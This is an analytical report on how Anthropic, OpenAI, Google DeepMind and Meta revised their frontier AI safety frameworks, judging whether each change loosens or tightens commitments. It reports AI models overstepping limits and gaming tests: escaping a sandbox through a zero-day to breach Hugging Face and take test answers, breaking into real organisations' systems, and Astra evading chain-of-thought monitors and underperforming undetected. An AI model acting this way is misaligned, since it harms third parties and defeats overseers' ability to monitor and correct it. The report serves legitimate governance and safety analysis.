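| 2.0 | ASL-3 safeguards described by outcome | Room to adapt as understanding improves | Feasibility or cost | Neutral |
| 2.0 | ASL-2 security no longer covers large-scale attacks or distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) | Models at that level were not yet dangerous | Models | Looser |
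| 2.0 | Lighter safeguards for internal use and trusted users | Safeguards should suit the setting | Feasibility or cost | Looser |
| 2.0 | Capability and Safeguards Reports, with internal critique and outside advice | A fuller picture for decision makers | None | Stricter |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 | Wording | Stricter |
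| 2.1 | No promise to write the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Feasibility or cost | Looser |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes all sophisticated insiders | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to harm than theft | Threats | Looser |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Requirements for stronger models become recommendations to the industry | One company cannot meet them alone, and rivals may not try | Feasibility or cost; competitors | Looser |
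| 3.0 | Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports | Public goals and fuller disclosure keep up the pressure | None | Stricter |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Freedom to pause in any circumstances spelled out | Readers found the text unclear | Wording | Neutral |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review and approves the reviewers | None given | None | Stricter |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | To track the threat better | Threats | Looser |
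| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular-clearance staff | Some material is too sensitive, and the company is growing | Feasibility or cost | Looser |
| 3.4 | Risk Reports may stop up to 30 days before publication | Late additions made thoroughness harder | Feasibility or cost | Looser |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose every redaction | None given, though it already did so | None | Stricter |
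| 3.4 | Several outside reviewers may divide a report between them | Clarification | Wording | Neutral |

Anthropic now tells outsiders more about its models than it did in 2023, but it commits itself to less. Of the twenty changes, eleven loosen the policy, five tighten it and four are neutral. Four of the five that tighten it concern reporting and review, while nine of the eleven that loosen it concern thresholds, tests or safeguards.

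Seven of the changes rest on findings about models, tests or threats, and none of the seven made the policy stricter. If Anthropic's first guesses had been wrong in both directions, one would expect at least a few to have done so. However, the count gives a footnote the same weight as a rewrite, and it leaves out the automated-research threshold, which made the policy stricter when Anthropic added it. Some loosening is also natural for a company that set its first thresholds cautiously and then learned more.

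### Version 2.0 and the limits of testing

The 2023 rule about overly conservative tests covered a model that passed the replication test and then turned out to be nowhere near dangerous. When Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint a year later, it cited no such model. It explained that it had wanted "to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level required ASL-3. Anthropic had therefore foreseen the direction of the change in version 1.0, but it had named a surprising test result as the evidence, and it instead changed its mind after reconsidering the threat. It may well have been right, but the log gives only the conclusion, so an outsider cannot check the reasoning.

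By then, Anthropic had already replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test, as it admitted in its review of the policy's first year. On one reading, the 2023 text required it to update the policy as well. Anthropic thought the new tasks better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

In the same review, Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and said that its teams had used the extra time to get better at drawing out the models' abilities. This is thin evidence for extending the interval from three months to six. If three more days produced noticeably better tests, that suggests the deadline was only slightly too tight. Anthropic also complained more broadly that frequent rounds left no time to improve the methods. That is a better argument for a longer interval, but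 it doesn't explain why the interval should be six months rather than four.

The loss of the sixfold buffer matters more, because version 2.0 kept Anthropic's rule of testing again at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and that rule was safe only with the buffer. If the true gap in effective compute between triggering a test and being dangerous is only threefold, a model can narrowly miss the trigger in one round of testing and pass the danger point before the next.

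Anthropic replaced the buffer with "informal estimates" of how further scaling would change a model's results. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This comes close to a signpost, an observation chosen in advance as a sign that an assumption is failing. Informal estimates would no longer be good enough if capabilities began to jump, but Anthropic didn't say how big the jump would have to be.

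The step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 may have broken the assumption that capabilities grow smoothly with computing power. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the step as worth several ordinary releases, and Anthropic uses it as its example of a large capability jump. A jump between two releases can still be smooth relative to the computing power behind them, so this doesn't prove that the assumption failed. It should still have prompted someone to ask whether the assumption held, and the current policy contains no numerical buffer.

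### Two promises in the spring of 2025

Before version 2.1, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. The promise was useful because it made the company write down what would count as dangerous before it had any scores that might tempt it to be lenient. Anthropic dropped the promise, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that tying tests to levels added needless complexity. The company could have met this objection to the scheme's design by promising to write the tests for each threshold in advance.

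Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It made such an upgrade within two months, when it activated ASL-3. The log shows no change to any threshold between then and the rewrite of February 2026, which removed the promise. Anthropic may have reconsidered every threshold and kept them all. The log records only differences between versions, so it would not show a review that changed nothing, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic kept the promise.

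Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any staff member whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were more likely than theft to lead to harm, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated research, it said the danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require theft.

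The argument is reasonable, but it does not depend on anything discovered that month, and Anthropic could have made it when it issued version 2.1 in March. The timing suggests that the approaching deadline prompted the change more than any new evidence did. Anthropic may have found out that the requirement was badly aimed only when it had to implement it, or its reasons may have been less innocent. An outsider would see the same sequence of events in either case.

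Mowshowitz objects in general to changes of this kind. He accepts that developers must be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar when a change responds to a "pending event", since people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a threshold shouldn't count. He thinks a company should sometimes honour a threshold it has come to consider silly, and accept the consequences. He was writing about thresholds in 2026, but the insider exclusion fits his description better than most of the changes in the log.

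### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 is the only revision for which Anthropic published an extended account of what it had expected and what had happened. According to that account, Anthropic had hoped the original policy would force its own teams to build safeguards in time and encourage other developers to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that the thresholds would help create agreement about when AI had become dangerous, and that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would be ready to help with protections that no company could provide alone.

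Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. It had built classifiers that it might not otherwise have built, and ASL-3 had proved practical to implement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same ideas.

The hoped-for agreement did not emerge because the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Meanwhile, governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

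The last of the four hopes was that governments would help, and its failure would change what the framework requires. Anthropic says it had recognised from the start that the strongest safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. It mentions no date or event by which it had planned to judge whether the help was coming. It could, for example, have committed to publishing a plan for the higher levels without binding government security standards if none had been set by the time ASL-3 came into force. Without such a rule, Anthropic decided what the failure meant after it had happened.

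The evidence that tests were ambiguous is also weaker support for a looser policy than it might seem. Since version 2.0, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. A company that can no longer make that case should apply the safeguards, and Anthropic did so with ASL-3 as a precaution. Ambiguity explains why Anthropic failed to persuade other people, but not why its commitments would be too strict. The case for loosening them therefore has to rest on feasibility and on competitors.

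On feasibility, Anthropic quotes a report by the research institute RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers (SL5) as "currently not possible". But in version 3.4 Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, one level lower, for novel weapons and automated research. The quotation shows that SL5 is out of reach, but it is much weaker evidence about SL4. Anthropic had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined and gave up the commitment before any model required it to define them, so nobody learned whether it could have met them.

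In Anthropic's defence, it made the change early. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", which at least avoids rewriting a rule while it is holding up a specific finished model. Anthropic could also have nominally kept the old promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. GovAI's verdict was mixed, but this kind of candour led it to favour the rewrite on balance.

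The strongest criticism is that the rewrite gave up what made the policy worth having. As Mowshowitz describes the original idea, everyone agrees in advance that if one thing happens, the company will do another. Such a commitment matters most when the company would rather not keep it. He now reads the frameworks of Anthropic and other leading developers "seriously" but no longer "literally". He expects a developer to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stays under the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but he objects that readers have to predict those decisions from the company's character because the text is no longer a reliable guide.

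The other half of the exchange, more disclosure, has gone better than Mowshowitz expected. He says he was wrong to be sceptical of Risk Reports, because Anthropic used the August 2026 edition to reveal a good deal of alarming information that it had no obligation to publish. His praise is more credible because he is also a severe critic of the report's arguments. Disclosure helps outsiders find mistakes, but it gives them no assurance about how Anthropic will respond.

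### The threshold for novel weapons

Three months after the rewrite, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The explanation in the log is limited to this purpose, with no evidence to compare with earlier versions.

The new definition is unusually concrete. It covers weapons whose effects would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The team trying to make one has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the leading specialist the team would otherwise need at every stage, from designing the agent to using it. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

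The more precise threshold is easier to apply but leaves out some cases. Mowshowitz considers the replacement of scarce experts a sensible main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Suppose a model cannot do a leading virologist's job but can make each of twenty ordinary scientists somewhat better at theirs, and together they succeed. The danger would be the same, but the model might not meet the definition. The table therefore classes the change as looser, although Anthropic could reply that the old wording was vague enough to be read either way. The new threshold assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier, and Anthropic has not said what would show that this is no longer true.

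### What the Risk Reports say about their own limits

Anthropic states its assumptions much more fully in its Risk Reports than in the policy. The practice began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that a deployed model would, on its own initiative, do something that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report rated this risk very low but not fully negligible. Reviewers inside Anthropic and at METR agreed with the rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it.

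In the pilot, Anthropic told readers in advance when to stop relying on its conclusion, which its policy has never done for its thresholds. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the assessment was meant to hold for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and for future models within "a specified scope of applicability". Anthropic (2025) based the pilot largely on evidence up to 20 August, and by the time it published the document on 28 October, it had already released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the assessment did not cover.

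A scope of this kind protects against applying an old conclusion to a new model. It doesn't help if the conclusion was wrong about the old model or about the company's own safeguards. Anthropic's next report was wrong about the company's safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent security incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts.

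Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January 2026. It had already happened when Anthropic published its "very low" rating in February, but the company did not find out about it until August.

The policy had not specified that a break-in of this kind would change the rating, and it isn't obvious from the argument in the August report that the rating should have changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its misalignment case as eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to plan or do harm without revealing it in their written reasoning or actions. Later claims are that undetected misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely, and that Anthropic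 would probably catch most dangerous behaviour before it led to catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still thought these arguments probably supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

This is a sensible response to a surprise, but it barely changes the argument. Mowshowitz thinks the incidents are direct evidence against one part of it. Anthropic relies on noticing when models misbehave, yet it failed to notice open internet connections in some 141,000 test runs until trouble at OpenAI led it to look. He is inclined to call the risk "medium". He also points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", so neither he nor Anthropic can show that the other is wrong.

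Anthropic does identify what its case depends on. It concedes that if the first claim is false, many of the others fail with it, and it lists four ways in which it might be mistaken:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise that they are being tested more often than it thinks.
- Some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts, and be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

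A reader can use these admissions to decide where to look for trouble, but they would need a measurement attached to serve as evidence for revising the policy. One way a model might do harm is by planting hidden flaws in code to help a future model. Anthropic says it would invest in further protections against this if they were required. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic should say when they would be required and commit to acting then.

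Some of the necessary numbers already exist. Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for sabotage in its models' internal work. A second stage filters out false alarms, and staff then review about 50 cases a week. By Mowshowitz's account of the published tests, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but for two kinds of case it also discarded most of the real sabotage. Anthropic could state how many planted acts of sabotage the monitors may miss before the company withdraws its claim that it would probably catch a real one.

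The weapons section of the August report describes a plainer failure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic then retroactively raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Few companies publicly revise their past ratings, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. But the rating depended on a simple condition, that the classifiers were on, and a routine check of which traffic passed through them would have revealed the gap much earlier. Both discoveries changed ratings, but neither has led Anthropic to change a threshold in the policy.

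METR's review of the misalignment section had little chance of finding errors like these. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could test whether the report's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they could not discover that a filter was off or that a test machine was online. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

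METR had much wider access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Access to raw records had also mattered in the case of the break-ins. While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, and through them the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

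## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have explained their revisions in general terms, such as lessons from testing and advice from experts, without tying any change to a particular result. The strongest evidence against any of the three frameworks came in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI tightened its safeguards within weeks and announced that it would rewrite its framework. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, still seems to be in force in early December 2026.

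The table covers OpenAI's one full revision, Google DeepMind's second and third versions, and Meta's second. It uses the same labels as the table of Anthropic's changes.

| Version | Change | Stated reason | Label | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2, 15 April 2025 | Two levels, High and Critical, replace four | The lower levels played no part in running the policy | Wording | Neutral |
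| OpenAI 2 | Release at High allowed with sufficient safeguards; the old limit was medium | Reducing risk need not mean reducing capability | Wording | Looser |
| OpenAI 2 | Persuasion leaves the framework | It does not fit the definition of severe harm | Threats | Looser |
| OpenAI 2 | Nuclear and radiological risks become a research category | High physical barriers, and secrecy that limits study | Threats; feasibility or cost | Looser |
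| OpenAI 2 | Replication and long-range autonomy become research categories | The accounts of these threats are immature | Threats | Looser |
| OpenAI 2 | New research categories for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and undermining safeguards | Both could weaken existing protections | Threats | Stricter |
| OpenAI 2 | Automated tests for every covered model, with deeper studies where needed | Faster releases need tests that scale | Feasibility or cost | Neutral |
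| OpenAI 2 | Separate assessment of each safeguard | The old method was flawed | Tests | Stricter |
| OpenAI 2 | Safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use | More capable models need protections suited to each risk | Models | Stricter |
| OpenAI 2 | Safeguards Reports | To support informed decisions | None | Stricter |
| OpenAI 2 | Lower priority for safety drills | Continuous attack testing is more durable | None | Looser |
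| OpenAI 2 | Safeguards may change if a rival lacks comparable ones | A rival could raise the risk for everyone | Competitors | Looser |
| Google DeepMind 2, 4 February 2025 | A recommended security level for each threshold | To show where protection against theft matters most | None | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind 2 | Thresholds for deceptive models replace one for self-replication | A model might deliberately undermine human control | Threats | Neutral |
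| Google DeepMind 3, 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added | Research on how AI manipulates people | Threats | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind 3 | Safety reviews extended to some large internal deployments | Internal use can also be dangerous | Threats | Stricter |
| Meta 2, 2026 | Loss of control joins the dangers Meta tests for | Changes in technology and in its understanding of risk, its general ground for updates | None | Stricter |

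Six of OpenAI's twelve changes loosen its framework and four tighten it. Six of the twelve rest at least partly on findings about models, tests or threats, and three of those loosen the framework while three tighten it. None of Anthropic's seven changes of this kind tightened its policy. The contrast is rough, because one of OpenAI's three stricter changes is mainly a promise to do research.

### OpenAI's first revision

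OpenAI (2023) published its framework as a beta on 18 December 2023. It scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Fourteen months later, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) announced a revision, crediting "real-world testing, expert feedback, and emerging research". It promised to refine its risk thresholds but didn't say which results showed they needed refining.

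In version 2, OpenAI defines a High capability as one that significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that opens a new route with no ready precedent. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That explanation is odd for "medium", since Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above that level.

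The two accounts are compatible. In the beta, OpenAI based release decisions on the score a model got after safeguards were applied. A model with high capability could therefore be released if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. OpenAI now calls this method flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score low on a weapons test, but that score doesn't show how long the refusals would hold against someone determined to get around them.

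OpenAI's replacement is more sensible. For each route to harm, OpenAI identifies safeguards, chooses how to measure their efficacy, and sets a level they must reach, but it doesn't publish those levels in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post comparing the two versions, praises the clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The table classes the change as looser because, although OpenAI improved on the beta's poor measurement, it replaced the beta's fixed limit with its own judgement that the risk is sufficiently low.

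OpenAI gave its fullest explanations for the risks it stopped tracking. It moved nuclear risks to the research tier because a weapon needs fissile material and classified expertise, and because nobody can study the danger fully without access to secret information. While the first reason is about the threat itself, the second is about OpenAI's ability to measure it and would apply even if the danger were large.

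OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide answers, and that the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm. It would rely instead on its usage policies and investigations of influence operations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has a part to play but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking the risk. He points to the beta's Critical threshold for persuasion, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He also put OpenAI's argument to o3, one of the company's own models. Its response called the reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

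The objection is a good one. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could presumably talk some people into mass violence, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Leaving persuasion out makes sense if no model is likely to become that persuasive, or if people would notice in time to respond. Either assumption could be false, and OpenAI named no measurement that would lead it to bring persuasion back.

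OpenAI also borrowed from its rivals. It notes that its new reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria for tracking a capability. Meta had published four of them ten weeks earlier in much the same words. OpenAI added the fifth, that a risk must be measurable.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. To measure their full ability, it had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

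The models had no direct internet access in the test environment and could only install software packages through an internal proxy. They found a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's makers) in the proxy and used it to work their way through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its servers using stolen credentials and further zero-days, and took the solutions from its production database. OpenAI concluded that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

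Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team noticed the activity independently. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's technical report on the breach, published in late August. On 27 June, a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

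OpenAI had already warned, in the cybersecurity section of version 2, that models able to get past its sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. But at the High level, it required safeguards against misaligned models only for "large-scale internal deployment". A test is much smaller, and the developer deliberately removes some protections for it. OpenAI was relying on the sandbox to make up for their absence.

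A second assumption was that internal deployments and major training runs were the riskiest activities, so OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the escaped model was unmonitored because the company had underestimated it.

The incident was therefore unusually clear evidence for revising the framework, because it gave OpenAI reason to extend its safeguards to testing, whatever level a model had reached. OpenAI promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group under the framework, but didn't mention the framework's thresholds or scope in that disclosure.

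It also raises a question about Sol's rating. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Nobody asked the models to attack Hugging Face, and they devised the route themselves, so they arguably met the second condition in July. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target, or that the prototype did the hardest parts. The framework doesn't define "hardened", so this reply would be difficult to check. On 7 August, OpenAI still described Sol as having been assessed at High.

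### From the Astra finding to the release

That day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI based this finding on several days of internal tests and on expert opinion. The finding was a trigger for action under the existing framework, whereas the break-in was evidence for revising the framework itself.

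OpenAI's responses to the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding overlapped. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In September, OpenAI described that pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident. After the Astra finding, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

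When OpenAI called for a broader approach on 18 August, it cited the incident, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its own research as joint causes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, now that its models were approaching the Critical levels imagined in it.

By 1 September, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of its ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened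 operating system from an ordinary user's account. The evidence for the designation is strong, and it also showed that ExploitBench was no longer much use for measuring models at this level.

Two days later OpenAI released the model.

### What version 2 specified and what OpenAI improvised

| Subject | Version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI's conduct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a model is Critical | The Safety Advisory Group weighs test results and other evidence | Acted once it could not rule Critical out, and confirmed the level 25 days later |
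| Development | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for Critical | Paused the Astra work that failed new security requirements and continued the rest |
| Security | A list of practices for High, none for Critical | Isolated test environments, restricted networks, stronger protection of model weights |
| Monitoring | One possible safeguard among several | Automatic checks on every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces |
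| Release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | General release, with advanced cybersecurity work limited at first to a small group of testers |
| The framework itself | OpenAI expects to update it before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August and released Astra under version 2 |

The most important passage in version 2 is the instruction to "halt further development". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of the model until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Slowing is less than halting, but OpenAI had written that the halt would last only until it had *specified* suitable safeguards. On a literal reading, it could have met that condition by publishing a list of safeguards, which is much easier than putting them in place.

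OpenAI did publish a list on 7 August, the day it announced the finding. The list is short, and OpenAI didn't call it a standard for Critical models. By the time OpenAI formally designated Astra, the safeguards existed, so the halt may never have applied. That depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the August list counts as a specification, and OpenAI had settled neither point in advance. It had also written that models merely *forecast* to reach Critical needed extra safeguards during development, and its conduct in August was consistent with that.

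Much of what OpenAI improvised was better than what it had written down. The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. In June the default was the opposite, and staff looked at an alert and let the evaluation run. OpenAI said the monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is a substantial commitment. It could hardly have specified all of this in April 2025, before it knew how its models would escape.

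The drawback is that OpenAI decided what would be safe enough for a Critical model while it had one waiting for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether 91.5 per cent was enough, because the company hadn't published a required figure beforehand. OpenAI could also have reported an improvement if Astra had scored 80 per cent.

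OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks too.

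Version 2 covers this situation reasonably well. If a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI requires the argument for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. One of its illustrative tests of oversight is whether monitors catch a high proportion of harmful acts by a model that testers have made as hostile as they like. Astra's results count against the monitors on that test. OpenAI responds that the model evaded them mainly when told to, that it otherwise behaved better than Sol, and that OpenAI relies on alignment first and monitoring second. That may be right, but it makes OpenAI depend more on the alignment tests, and tests in general are less trustworthy when a model can underperform unnoticed. OpenAI called the trend serious and kept investigating, but it didn't say how much further monitoring could decline before it would stop relying on it.

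### Whether a new Preparedness Framework has appeared

No version 3 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The system card for Astra, which OpenAI (2026) was still updating on 29 September, gives the Critical rating under the existing framework. The Frontier Governance Framework dates from May, before the incident, so it isn't the promised rewrite.

OpenAI has published parts of what a new version might contain. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which could mean the next Preparedness Framework or a separate document. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, set out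 OpenAI's safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to protections against misuse after release.

OpenAI's practice has moved a long way from its written policy. Readers have to piece together what it now requires of a Critical model from blog posts, and the company can change the practices those posts describe without following the procedure for changing the framework. The delay in updating the framework is understandable, because OpenAI was learning quickly and a rushed version could have been out of date in a month.

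### Google DeepMind's first three versions

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 1 of its framework, published in May 2024, set them for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The autonomy threshold described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers.

In version 2 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced its self-replication threshold with two levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to work out how to pursue a goal by stealth. Anthropic had downgraded its own replication threshold four months earlier, and OpenAI moved replication to its research tier two months later. Within about six months, three leading developers had stopped treating self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. They may have reached the same sound conclusion independently,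 or they may have followed each other's reasoning, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence that the change was right. None of them justified the change with an experiment.

Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework also contains one of the better statements of when a safeguard stops working. The company proposed to watch for deception by automatically monitoring a model's written reasoning, but recognised that it might need other protections once a model could scheme in ways that monitors couldn't follow. It had no such protections ready and said they needed research. Still, the framework states both the assumption that the reasoning is readable and the kind of observation that would disprove it. OpenAI's results for Astra are an early observation of that kind, although they concern another company's model under adversarial instructions.

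In version 3 of its framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that could cause severe harm if someone misused them to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, and wrote more about models that might resist correction or shutdown. It attributed the revision to experience with earlier versions and to its own research on manipulation.

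Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. The two thresholds differ in detail, but the companies were considering much the same danger, had access to much the same published research, and moved in opposite directions. At least one of them has probably misjudged the danger. A study measuring how far conversations with a model shift people's decisions, and for how long, could help settle the matter, but neither company has said what result would change its mind.

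### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was best known for releasing model weights for anyone to download. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels of risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios, the risk was critical and Meta would stop development. If a model gave significant help but not enough to carry out the scenario, the risk was high and Meta would not release it. Meta could release models of moderate risk.

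Meta's 2026 Advanced AI Scaling Framework still starts from catastrophic outcomes, and the clearest change is in scope. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it reported testing the model for loss of control as well as the two older dangers, and described the tests as part of its updated framework. The framework also covers models that Meta initially keeps closed, and now treats releasing their weights as a reason to update the risk report.

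Both changes make sense for a company whose models had become more autonomous and which no longer released all of them openly. Meta's general reason for updating the framework is that technology and Meta's understanding of risk develop. That reason fits both changes, but it would also fit almost any other. If Meta added loss of control to the framework because of something it saw in its own models, outsiders would learn a good deal from knowing what it was.

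### Inferring motives from versions

Comparing versions can reveal changes that a developer doesn't point out. In its log for version 2, OpenAI mentions that it removed the terms "low" and "medium", but not that medium had been the highest level at which it would release a model. Comparing versions also shows when each change took effect and any reason the developer gave.

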